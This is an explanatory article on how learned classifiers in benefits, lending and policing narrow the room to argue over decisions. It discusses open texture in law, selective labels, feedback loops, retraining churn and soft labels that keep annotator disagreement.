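# Ambiguity and Contestability in Machine-Learning Decisions

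## Open rules and learned classifiers

A learned classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories using a function fitted to past examples; older programs for the same work followed rules written by hand. Lenders use classifiers on credit applications, hospitals on patients and public agencies on benefit claims, and in many of these settings a written rule already governs the decision. Two competent readers can disagree in good faith about what a written rule requires in a particular case, and the person affected can argue for the reading that favours her. A classifier turns the same case into a number and then into a yes or a no. Since the late 2010s, lawyers and social scientists have debated whether a system built around a classifier can keep some of this room for argument. Another question is how keeping it would affect accuracy, the share of decisions that match the answer the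 system's builders treat as correct.

Most of the difficulty can be seen in a hypothetical welfare rule that pays two adults less if they "live as a couple" than if they merely share a flat. An official has to decide which applies in each claim, and no instrument measures it. One pair shares a bed but keeps separate money, while another still shares a mortgage and a bank account years after breaking up because neither can afford to move out.

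### Why written rules stay open to argument

The standard account comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Hart's claim that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty. The rule plainly bans cars, but it may or may not ban scooters. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation led by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, works through two readings of the scooter case, one that results in a fine and one that doesn't. Hart called the unavoidable doubt at the border of general words "open texture". *H. L. A. Hart and the “open texture” of language* (Bix, 1991) traces the idea to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Waismann thought that no definition can provide for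 every case that might arise.

Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* starts from a list that attributes language's fringe of indeterminacy to ambiguity and several forms of vagueness, including open texture. "Live as a couple" is ambiguous in the strict sense if one official takes it to mean sharing a household budget and another takes it to mean having a romantic relationship. It is also vague, because even officials who agree on the budget reading cannot say how much sharing is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* illustrates vagueness with a law under which driving on bald tyres is careless. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, so by repetition no tyre ever goes bald. The conclusion is false, yet nobody can identify the molecule at which the reasoning fails.

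Ambiguity differs from uncertainty. An official who does not know whether two claimants hold a joint account is uncertain, and a bank statement would settle the question. Such evidence cannot resolve an ambiguity, so someone has to choose a reading and defend it. Legal writers often use "ambiguity" to cover vagueness as well, counting any text with more than one reasonable interpretation as ambiguous. This broader usage does little harm as long as it excludes uncertainty.

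Legal philosophers disagree about whether uncertainty does stay outside. Ronald Dworkin held that a question of legal rights virtually always has a right answer, even if it is hard to find. Hart held that the law does not settle some borderline cases, and that the judge then has discretion, the authority to choose among permissible decisions. The disagreement matters for machines because a probability fits Dworkin's view far better than Hart's. A 55% chance that these two are a couple makes sense if there is a fact about whether they are, but it is hard to see what the 55% would refer to if the law has left the choice to the official.

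The real case of *Garner v Burr* shows how ordinary this sort of dispute is. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle without pneumatic tyres on British roads, and Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him. The appeal court reversed their decision, reasoning that Parliament meant the Act to cover anything on wheels behind a tractor, because iron tyres damage roads. The courts disagreed even though everyone involved spoke competent English and nobody disputed the facts. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, they gave different weight to the principles that judges should read criminal statutes narrowly and that they should pursue the purpose for which Parliament legislated.

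Fuller replied to Hart that a rule's application can be in doubt even outside the penumbra, in cases that do not look marginal. He imagined a group that wants to set up a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer explains, the truck counts as a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought it was unclear whether the rule covered it until one asked what the rule was for. A woman who shares a home, an account and a surname with her disabled cousin, and manages his money because he cannot, resembles a spouse on every form the office holds. If Fuller is right, she may still have an excellent argument that the couple rule was never meant for her.

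Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that because the same legal text supports different readings, no reading is final by nature. The person affected can therefore contest the reading the authority adopted, and an independent court has to settle the matter and give reasons. Contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and get it changed, depends on the rule being open to argument. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt calls ambiguity "not a 'bug' but a 'feature'", and she pairs contestability with predictability, since people also need to foresee how the law will affect them.

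Open rules make decisions less predictable. Two officials who read "couple" differently will pay two identical households different amounts, and the households may never find out. A person who loses a borderline case can also complain that the judge imposed a duty on her that did not definitely exist when she acted. Legislatures therefore use both precise and vague rules. They set a numerical speed limit, for example, and add a vague offence of careless driving to cover what the limit does not. The British rate of value added tax is 20%, and letting each tax collector interpret it would weaken the rule of law. Automating the couple rule is appealing partly because a program treats identical files identically.

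### From "code is law" to rules that learn

Lawrence Lessig made his slogan "code is law" famous in a 1999 book. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000) summarizes his argument that the design of software constrains what people can do online as effectively as a statute, and that programmers settle that design. One of his examples is an online certificate of age. A designer can build it to reveal only that the holder is an adult, or to also reveal her name, address and profession, and this choice determines how much privacy she has. Lessig worried about who makes such choices. He did not claim that code leaves no room for interpretation, and he insisted that people can rewrite it.

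Later writers made that further claim. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, put software at the strict end of the scale lawyers use, which runs from rules to looser standards. Grimmelmann argued that rules in software are "free from ambiguity, discretion, and subversion" because a computer makes the decision. Hassan and De Filippi (2017), in *The Expansion of Algorithmic Governance*, contrasted copyright law, which a court applies after the event and may have to interpret, with a copy-protection scheme. The scheme stops the listener from making another copy of a song, so a judge never considers what the rule means.

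Much of the present question comes from Hassan and De Filippi's claim that machine learning gets round some of these limits. They argued that systems that learn from incoming data keep refining their rules to fit the circumstances, and so replicate some of the flexibility and ambiguity of natural language. But they had serious reservations, because learned rules can discriminate against minorities, rules tailored to each person undermine equality before the law, and people may find it hard to question the legitimacy of a rule that keeps changing.

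The claim combines adaptiveness and ambiguity, but a rule can have one without the other. A rule is adaptive if it changes over time, and ambiguous if it admits more than one reading at a given moment. A classifier that its operators refit every month may be adaptive to some degree, but on any given day it produces one output for each file. Hildebrandt also argues against the idea that learning supplies adaptiveness, because somebody still has to specify in advance how the system will respond to the model's output, typically by fixing a threshold. One has to trace an individual claim through the system to see how much openness remains.

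### How a classifier reaches a decision

In a lecture on law and machine learning, Hildebrandt (2018) used Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, under which a program learns from experience if its performance on a task, according to some measure, improves with that experience. People must therefore supply the task, the measure and the experience before learning starts. Hildebrandt said that the politics lie in who gets to determine these three things.

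For the couple rule, the experience consists of old claims. The office cannot enter everything about a claimant's life into a program, so it describes each claim by a list of variables: same address, joint account, years at the address, and children in common. Anything the list omits can no longer affect the outcome. If a claimant wrote three pages about why she still lives with her former partner, her claim becomes a row in which "same address" is 1 and "joint account" is 1, and her explanation is left out. Choosing the variables already involves interpreting the rule, and Hildebrandt calls this an invisible form of interpretation because developers make the choice and nobody has to publish reasons for it.

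Each old claim then needs a label, the answer that the program will learn to reproduce. Usually the office uses the decision its staff reached at the time. If five caseworkers would have split three to two, the file still records only the answer of the one who handled the claim. Losing that disagreement is probably the largest single loss of openness in the process, and it happens before the program is trained. Labels can also mislead when nobody disagrees about them. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, describes a model that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk and was highly accurate on its data. Doctors saw at once that the ranking was backwards. Hospitals routinely admitted asthma patients, and admission may have kept their recorded outcomes good.

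Fitting comes next. The developers pick a family of functions, and an algorithm searches within it. A simple and common choice gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

Here the x's are the variables, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and p is the score. The algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise a penalty, usually the sum of −log p over the claims labelled "couple" and −log(1 − p) over the others. More elaborate models replace the weighted sum with a far more complicated function, but their developers often use the same penalty. Developers cannot avoid building in assumptions at this stage because, as Mitchell argues and Hildebrandt accepts, a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying an unseen case. The office keeps one function, though others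 might have fitted the old claims about as well and treated some new claimants differently.

The penalty also determines what a score means. Suppose 100 old claims have identical variables and 55 of them are labelled "couple". If the model gives each claim a score of p, the total penalty is −55 log p − 45 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.55. A well-fitted score therefore approximates the share of similar claims that carried the label. Developers call scores calibrated when this holds on new cases, so that about 70% of claims scored 0.7, for example, turn out positive. A score of 0.55 preserves some openness by reflecting the split in the labels, but it doesn't show the reason for the split. The variables may omit a fact that would have separated the two groups, in which case the office is uncertain and should investigate. Or the caseworkers may have known every fact and read the rule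 in two ways, in which case the office faces an ambiguity that no investigation will resolve.

A threshold turns a score into a decision. In an invented example with round figures, the office has 1,000 new claims, its scores are calibrated, and it treats everyone who scores 0.5 or higher as part of a couple.

| Claims | Score | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.05 | not a couple | 30 |
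| 200 | 0.95 | couple | 10 |
| 200 | 0.55 | couple | 90 |

The model makes about 130 errors, so its accuracy is 87%. The group at 0.55 contains a fifth of the claims but more than two thirds of the errors. The model is right 55% of the time in that group, barely better than a coin flip, and 95% of the time on the other 800 claims. The decision doesn't show this difference, because a household at 0.55 gets the same letter and the same cut as one at 0.95.

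For calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 makes the fewest errors, but an office need not weigh all errors equally. At 0.6, everyone in the middle group would keep the single rate. Errors would rise to 150 and accuracy would fall to 85%, but the number of people who wrongly lose money would drop from 100 to 10. An office that considers a wrongful cut more than about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful payment (0.55 divided by 0.45) should prefer the higher threshold despite its lower accuracy. An official who gave doubtful claimants the benefit of the doubt would make the same judgment case by case, and each claimant could argue with her about it. In the automated office, someone makes that judgment once for all 200 households when setting the threshold.

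The middle group also leaves out some arguable cases. Fuller's truck would score high on any model of vehicles, and the woman who looks after her cousin probably scores 0.95. If past caseworkers all read "couple" one way when another reading was just as defensible, the labels will be consistent and the scores will be near 0 or 1, even though a court might well adopt the other reading. A calibration check would not reveal this, because it compares scores with labels and takes the labels as given.

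### Rival models and imprecise reasons

Hildebrandt's remedy is what she calls agonistic machine learning. *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018) first proposed it as an obligation on developers, lawyers and the people subject to a system to bring adversarial questioning back into the system's computational architecture. The following year, Hildebrandt argued that any person can be computed in many ways, sometimes radically different ones, so a company or government that bases decisions on machine learning should have to explore and enable alternative ways of turning the same person or event into data and modelling it. She took "agonistic" from democratic theory, where it refers to disagreement that keeps a society's assumptions under challenge, partly because security researchers were already using "adversarial machine learning" to mean defending systems against attack. Drawing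 on research reform, she proposed that developers should declare their whole sequence of design choices, report performance on several measures, and register the design in advance when they claim to have confirmed something.

In the benefits office, this might mean a second model built only on financial variables, or one trained on labels supplied by claimants' advisers. If the two models disagreed about a household, the household would have a concrete argument that the first result depended on a choice and could have been different. This is attractive because the household could challenge the variables and labels, which is where the interpretation happens. But agonistic machine learning, as defined, only requires the office to produce alternatives and doesn't specify which model governs when they conflict. Somebody must still decide the claim, and in Hildebrandt's own account of law, a court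 has the last word. Her argument is also conceptual and doesn't estimate how much less accurate the alternatives would be.

The sociologist Elena Esposito sees a different danger, in the explanations that people demand from opaque systems. In *Transparency versus explanation* (2021), she argues that a machine's obscurity is not an obstacle in itself, because a machine could explain a decision as a judge does. A judge does not disclose her neurons or even her train of thought; she offers legal reasons after the fact, which others can test. But legal reasons work partly because they are imprecise. To challenge a decision, a person needs a standpoint independent of the decision maker's, and she can develop one only if the stated grounds bear more than one reasonable interpretation. A machine's explanation instead lists formal steps, so Esposito concludes that such systems explain "too much,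 and too precisely". One can catch a mistake in a step, but there is no interpretation to dispute, because the machine did not interpret anything.

A caseworker might write to a claimant that she and the person she lives with "run their household together in the way couples do", and she could answer that lodgers share bills too. A letter generated by the system might instead list "joint account" as adding 0.21 to the score and "same address" as adding 0.17. She could challenge the first item by proving that the account was closed in March. If the account is still open, the letter gives her nothing to dispute, although her real objection is that a joint account should not count for so much.

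Esposito is right that the room for argument has narrowed, but her premise that nothing was interpreted is true only of the machine. People interpreted the rule when they chose the variables and the labels, and a procedure that let the claimant challenge those choices would restore the argument that the itemised letter prevents. Her evidence comes mainly from formal models of legal argument, whose designers concede that the level of detail may confuse readers. Language models can now easily produce loosely worded reasons, which weakens her point that machines cannot manage ambiguity, but those reasons may have nothing to do with the decision.

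### Uncertainty, contestability and discretion

Proposals to "put ambiguity back" into automated decisions have different aims. An office can restore uncertainty by making the system indicate doubt where it now gives a definite answer, contestability by giving claimants the means to challenge a result and have it changed, or discretion by letting an official choose. COHUBICOL's *From Text-Driven Law to Automated Regulation* (2019) describes discretion as a power that street-level officials exercise within legal limits and must answer for, rather than an absence of legal norms. It also says that automation moves this power to the system's developer.

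An office can achieve any one of these without the others. It might print "55% likely to be a couple" on the letters to the middle group, but cut their payments regardless and hear no appeals. The recipients can then see the uncertainty but can't use it. It might instead hide the scores and bind its staff to the threshold, while an independent tribunal hears the claimant's case and can overturn the cut. She can then contest the decision, but the staff have gained no discretion and she doesn't know how uncertain the decision was. Or it might let each caseworker overrule the score freely, without giving reasons or facing review. That restores discretion but also the old unequal treatment, and the claimant may be worse off than under the machine because her payment now depends on which caseworker handles her file.

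Printing the score does not affect accuracy, because all 130 errors remain. Discretion changes decisions, but in the middle group a caseworker improves on the threshold only if she gets fewer than 90 of the 200 claims wrong, as measured by the labels. Contestability can make measured accuracy misleading. Suppose a tribunal rules that flatmates who merely share bills are not couples, and the office reverses 40 cuts that were correct under the old labels. The system now makes 170 errors by those labels, and its accuracy falls from 87% to 83%, although each of the 40 changes brought a decision into line with the law.

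## Does retraining make a rule flexible?

Hassan and De Filippi based their case for learned rules on retraining, in which an operator fits the classifier again on newer data. If a rule keeps adjusting to circumstances, perhaps nobody needs to restore ambiguity by hand. But a learned rule does not change most of the time. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that updating a model after every decision is usually impractical, so operators deploy a fixed model for a period and then refit it on that period's data.

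If the benefits office retrains its model every January, its rule adapts over time but becomes no more open to argument. A woman who files a claim in March gets the same answer whatever she argues. Under a statute, even one that has not changed for years, she could argue for a reading that no official has adopted.

### What an update does to individual cases

Suppose the old model makes 130 errors in 1,000 claims and the new one makes 120. The update could have changed only 10 decisions, or as many as 250 if the new model corrects all 130 old errors and makes 120 new ones. In that second case, the 120 newly misjudged households get a different letter although nothing in their lives has changed. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) study such changes in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* and warn that an update can flip particular predictions unpredictably even as it improves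 overall performance.

Operators can partly predict these flips. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) describes training a second model on a resample of the same data and checking where the two disagree. On all eight datasets, this disagreement predicted which answers would flip on retraining better than the first model's uncertainty did. The datasets come from chemistry, so the result may not carry over to benefit claims, but it suggests that a decision can be unstable even when its score is far from the threshold.

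Updating a model can also change the grounds for its decisions. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) notes that an update can considerably alter a model's structure, and that different structures can produce identical predictions. A claimant might prove that she closed the joint account, only to learn that the new version refuses her because of her address. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) observes that an update can also invalidate advice about how to qualify next time after the person has acted on it.

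Operators choose when to retrain, and *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the choice as a balance between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes. Retraining less often might give people more stable decisions with little downside. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) cites evidence that less frequent retraining improved accuracy and lowered costs, but this evidence covers only time-series forecasts.

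### Outcomes that nobody observes

Retraining can also fail to correct a rule that is wrong. In lending, approved applicants repay or default, and their outcomes become the labels used to train the next model. Refused applicants have no loan to repay, so they contribute no labels. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and it can affect most applicants. In 2012 the online lender LendingClub rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications, or 86%, according to figures in *Hidden Tails* (2026). About 46% of all applications had credit scores below 660, and the data contain no issued loans in that range.

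A lender might approve only applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is above 0.6. If its model gives 0.5 to a group of 1,000 applicants, perhaps people with short credit histories, the lender refuses them all, even if 80% would have repaid. Because it never lends to them, it has no repayment outcomes for the group. When it refits the model next year, the fitting algorithm adds up errors only over applicants with known outcomes, so no term in the sum pushes the group's score upwards. The lender's checks don't reveal the mistake either, because they compare scores with outcomes only among approved applicants, for whom the model may be excellent.

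*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lender that repeatedly refits its scorecard on the people it has accepted. Tested on accepted applicants, the scorecard appeared to let through about 1.4% bad loans. On a representative sample of new applicants, the figure was about 21%.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on approved applicants can end up as far from the right one as the lender's family of models allows. In their example, every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have a characteristic that the starting model counts against them. The lender approves only the other tenth, and because they all repay, the model seems to be correct. Refitting on these approvals pushes the weight on the characteristic to its maximum, although the best weight based on all applicants'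 outcomes is zero. Their remedy scores refused applicants under worst-case assumptions about repayment, but how much the lender knows about those applicants limits how tight its guarantee can be.

Selection can also help the group that past decisions disfavoured. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) models managers who are biased against Black applicants. The Black applicants they do hire tend to have strengths that the data omit, so they perform well. An algorithm trained on employees' performance then recommends more Black applicants than it would have if the managers had been unbiased. This can happen only if the managers hire some members of the group. The lender approves nobody in its group, so it gets no such evidence.

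Lenders often guess the missing labels, a practice called reject inference. The crudest version labels every refused applicant a defaulter, so each refusal is treated as evidence that it was correct. Kozodoi and colleagues tested more careful versions and found modest potential for improvement. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults, and argues that the bank's data cannot determine what correction to make. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates's finding that reject inference in a retraining cycle can raise accuracy while sharply reducing recall, the share of relevant cases that a model finds. At the German bank, for example, a model that predicted repayment for all 4,000 accepted applicants would be 96% accurate but would find none of the defaulters.

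### Feedback and performative prediction

Predictive policing has a similar gap, because officers discover crimes only where the software sends them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models two districts with an urn of red and black balls. Each day, the colour of the ball drawn determines which district the officer visits, and if she finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols depends on chance and the balls in the urn at the start, so it doesn't reflect the equal rates. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol.

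Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. Under the paper's formula, if reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, the 10% district ends up with 46% of patrols, close to its 48% share of crime. If reports carry a twentieth of the total weight, it ends up with 29%. The officer in this model picks her district at random each day, so randomness alone does not prevent a runaway loop. The system goes wrong because it counts the crimes found without adjusting for how often police looked.

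Patrols in the urn model distort the record of crime but don't change how much crime occurs. Some predictions also change the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call these predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank considers a borrower risky and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

One of their mathematical examples can be put in lending terms, with invented numbers. If a model rated everyone's risk at 50%, borrowers with a past missed payment would default 70% of the time. Each point of predicted risk above 50% makes credit more expensive, which adds a fifth of a point to the actual risk. A model fitted to the first loans predicts 70% for these borrowers, and this prediction raises their default rate to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, both the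 prediction and the default rate settle at 75%.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when retraining on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged. At a prediction of 75%, the predicted and observed default rates match exactly. A borrower who challenges her score will find that the lender's data fully support it, although the lender's own pricing caused some of the defaults. The stable model also may not be the most accurate. In this example, a model that predicted 83% would have a lower average squared error, because it would raise the default rate to 77% and so make the borrowers more predictable.

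Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the penalty function is well behaved and people react weakly enough to the model. When predictions strongly shape outcomes, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, a single stable model may not exist or may be infeasible to compute. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that the average outcome is αf* + βfₜ, where f* is a part that the model does not influence, such as the quality of a video, and fₜ is the current prediction. With a penalty δ on large predictions, retraining gives

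fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

The influence of the starting model fades as long as the size of β is less than 1 + δ. If β is 1.5, that influence grows by half each round without a penalty, but halves each round with δ = 2. The predictions then settle at a multiple of f*, however strong the feedback was. The result does not help the lender's refused group, because Hardt assumes the operator observes outcomes for every kind of case.

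### Leaving some decisions open

The lender can find its mistake by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it approves 50 of the 1,000 at random. The model predicts that 25 will repay, but about 40 do. If the true repayment rate were 50%, a result this high would occur about once in 84,000 trials, so the lender can be confident that the score is wrong. Each applicant had a 5% chance of approval, so each outcome represents 20 people, and the 40 repayments imply about 800 in the whole group. Once the lender refits the model with each of these outcomes weighted by 20, the group's score can rise to about 0.8.

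The trial risks a loss. On the scale that Kilbertus and colleagues use, a lender with a threshold of 0.6 gains 0.4 from a repaid loan and loses 0.6 from a default. If the model had been right about the group, the 50 trial loans would have lost 5 units. Because it was wrong, they gain 10, and approving the next 1,000 such applicants gains another 200. A lender that considers only these two possibilities should run the trial if it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that the group repays at 80%.

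Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that if a lender starts with too strict a threshold and its learning algorithm changes the rule only in response to errors on observed cases, it may never reach the best rule. This holds even if the best rule is itself a strict threshold, and more data of the same kind does not help. They simulated lenders using the distribution of FICO credit scores, with 10,000 applicants for each starting threshold. Those with starting thresholds of 650 or higher learned essentially useless rules. But a policy that gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval can learn the best rule from its own decisions if it weights the outcomes as above.

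Instead of tossing a coin, the lender could approve every nth applicant. The lender can also limit the experiment to people below the cut-off, so that no one above it loses a loan by chance. In a test on criminal records from Florida, with rearrest as the outcome, strict thresholds did slightly better at first. Policies with some randomness soon overtook them, and after 100 of the 200 rounds they were also ahead on the total accumulated during learning. Kilbertus and colleagues concede that these records probably have selective labels themselves.

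Evidence from real organisations is mixed. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, a lender that approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% among applicants accepted in the usual way. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) reports a better result for a résumé-screening algorithm that gives extra credit to candidates with uncertain but possibly high potential. On recruiting data from a Fortune 500 firm, the candidates it selected were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those selected by the firm's existing practice. The best policy also depends on the decision maker's patience. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) found that the best policy for someone who cares about long-run average reward explores, in contrast to the best policy for someone who discounts future rewards.

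Keeping a rule accurate over time can therefore require making some decisions at random. The 50 borrowers did not persuade anyone to lend to them, and the other 950 have no more say than before. Lotteries among borderline cases have the same limit. The trial does let the lender correct its rule, and similar applicants may get loans next year. Whether an agency may experiment in this way depends on what is at stake. Kilbertus and colleagues reject fully random decisions in criminal justice because that would mean releasing defendants by coin flip.

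### Overturned decisions as training data

Appeals offer another way to learn about refusals. When a reviewer overturns a refusal, the case gets a label that the system would not have produced. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) uses appeal records to build a system for judging e-commerce disputes. Reviewers had overturned the original decision in 19 of its 27 test cases. Those cases took an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 in the others. Reversals may therefore carry information that the original decisions lacked.

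Corrected labels also reflect who appeals. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 500 claimants who have advisers and 500 who don't. One in five of those with advisers appeals, compared with one in fifty of those without, and every appeal succeeds. If the office corrects only the labels of people who win appeals, it will correct 100 refusals in the first group and 10 in the second. If the variables reveal who tends to have an adviser, the next model will be more generous to the group that appeals more often, even though both groups had the same number of wrongful refusals.

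Real appeals can be just as uneven. *Fairness Drift* (2026) studies algorithmic property-tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, and finds that appeals and the resulting reductions rise steeply with property value. The appeals did not cancel the fairness gains from the county's new assessment system, but a model trained on the reductions would tend to favour owners of expensive homes. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) describes models that predict the outcomes of external health-insurance appeals, and notes that the models encode historical bias.

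If the office leaves unappealed refusals unlabelled, the selective labels problem returns. It would do better to have reviewers re-examine a random sample of those refusals, much as the lender approved 50 applicants at random. This would take staff time, but it would show how often the office is wrong about people who don't appeal.

Even with representative labels, retraining does not give a ruling its legal effect. If a tribunal decides that sharing bills does not make two flatmates a couple, its reasoning applies to every household in the same position, but the ruling changes only one label in the training data. If 110 of 200 similar claims are labelled "couple", a single reversal lowers the fitted score from 0.55 to 0.545, and all 200 households stay above the threshold of 0.5. Eleven of them would have to win before the next model changed the result for the others. To follow the ruling,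 the office has to relabel the similar claims or write an exception into the system.

### Versions and notice

To challenge a decision, a claimant has to know which rule produced it. An office that retrains its model would therefore need to keep every version in working order, with its threshold and dates of use, and store the version number and input data with each decision. A reviewer could then run a claim decided in March through both the March model and the current one. If the same data gave different answers, the claimant could argue that the result depended on the version rather than her circumstances.

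She would also need notice when an update changes a continuing payment. The office should tell her by letter that the model changed but her data did not, give the reasons under the new version, and allow her time to respond before it cuts the payment. If the office has advised her on how to qualify, it should honour that advice for a stated period, even if it updates the model.

Decisions already made by an older version are a harder problem. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) examines which past cases an operator should run through a new model on a limited computing budget, and whether to replace the old answer when the new one differs. In a benefits office, the choice of cases determines who finds out that an earlier refusal may have been wrong. When the answers differ, the office might reverse a refusal automatically but have a caseworker hear the claimant before withdrawing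 a payment, since the new model may be wrong.

Good records also help the operator learn. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that when scorecards change over time, analysts can treat selection as explained by the recorded data only if they know every change and the full approval policy. A caseworker who overrides a score for a reason missing from the file breaks this condition. Recording the reason would help both the analyst who refits the model and the claimant who wants to dispute that reason.

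## Keeping disagreement in the training labels

When a tribunal overturns a refusal, the office gets one corrected label. It could learn about disagreement much earlier by asking several officers to judge each old claim and training the classifier on all their answers. Developers of text classifiers already often collect several answers per item, but they usually discard the minority's answers before training.

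### Majority labels

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Several annotators label the same item, and the developers keep the majority's answer, an average or an expert's ruling as the single correct label and treat the remaining answers as noise. This works well for tasks like reading blurred house numbers, where a second opinion catches slips, but less well for tasks on which careful people keep disagreeing. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites agreement scores for two widely used datasets, 0.27 for one on emotions in online comments and 0.46 for one on hate speech. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement that chance would produce.

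Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that majority voting can produce inconsistent labels even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose two posts contain the same insult, and a different group of three annotators judges each post. If two annotators in the first group find the insult offensive but only one in the second group does, the posts get opposite labels, and the model has to learn from the contradiction.

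### Soft labels

Suppose ten officers judge one claim and six of them say "couple". A soft label records the split, so the target is 0.6 for "couple" and 0.4 for "not a couple". The developers can then fit the model with the usual penalty, whose general form is the cross-entropy loss,

L(p) = −Σ qₖ log pₖ

where qₖ is the share of officers who gave answer k and pₖ is the model's probability for it. For this claim the loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6, just as 55 "couple" labels among 100 similar claims gave a score of 0.55. The loss is smallest at the officers' shares for any number of answers, because it splits into two parts:

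L(p) = −Σ qₖ log qₖ + Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ)

The model cannot affect the first part. The second part is never negative and equals zero only when p matches q.

A majority label replaces the 0.6 with 1 and the 0.4 with 0, which leaves a loss of −log p. This loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the score for a closely contested claim towards certainty. Using natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 under the majority label and 1.85 under the soft label, while a score of 0.6 has losses of 0.51 and 0.67.

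An office with only one officer's answer per claim can still use similar claims to learn how officers' answers split, provided that it assigns claims to officers at random. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that a single annotator's answer per item corrected a model's scores as well as the full split did. So an office that collects ten answers per claim and keeps only the majority answer may teach its model less about disagreement than an office that collects one. Several answers to the same claim do help explain the split, because officers who saw the same evidence probably disagreed about how to interpret it or the rule.

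Majority labels can also hide the resulting overconfidence. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases. They applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme. The gap between scores and frequencies fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when they measured it against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against the annotators' answers. On four benchmarks, two of them with simulated annotators, the gap against annotators' answers was 55–87% smaller with a correction fitted to the full split than with temperature scaling.

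Soft labels helped much less on real judicial votes. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected votes from about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges decide whether a state has violated particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. A model trained on the court's majority decisions had an F1 score of 69.3 on unanimous decisions and 53.7 on split ones. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.) Training on the vote shares lowered the overall F1 from 68.0 to 65.2. On split decisions, the model's probabilities were still about 41 percentage points away from the vote shares. One likely reason is that judges split on only about 7% of the alleged violations, so the soft label and the majority label are the same for the rest.

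Soft labels also leave many decisions unchanged. A score of 0.6 is still above a threshold of 0.5, so the household in the 6–4 claim gets the same cut as before. The office does gain a score that better reflects the disagreement, and it can use that score to decide when the classifier should abstain.

### A separate output for each annotator

A soft label shows how many officers disagreed, but not which ones. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept this information by giving a model one output per annotator. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. The outputs share a language model that converts a post into numbers, and each adds its own small layer. Each output is trained only on the posts its annotator labelled. To classify a new post, the model predicts all 18 annotators' answers and takes a majority vote.

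This model had an F1 of 59.5 against the majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on those labels, and took 22.3 minutes to train instead of 20.5. Training an entirely separate model for each annotator gave an F1 of 53.5, presumably because some annotators had labelled too few posts. For emotions in Reddit comments, the shared model beat the ordinary one on two of six emotions with all 82 annotators, and on four of six with the 53 who had labelled the most, but the ranges largely overlapped. Keeping the annotators apart therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, even when measured against majority labels. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) reports a similar model that failed to beat its baseline, but defends the approach because it captures minority views.

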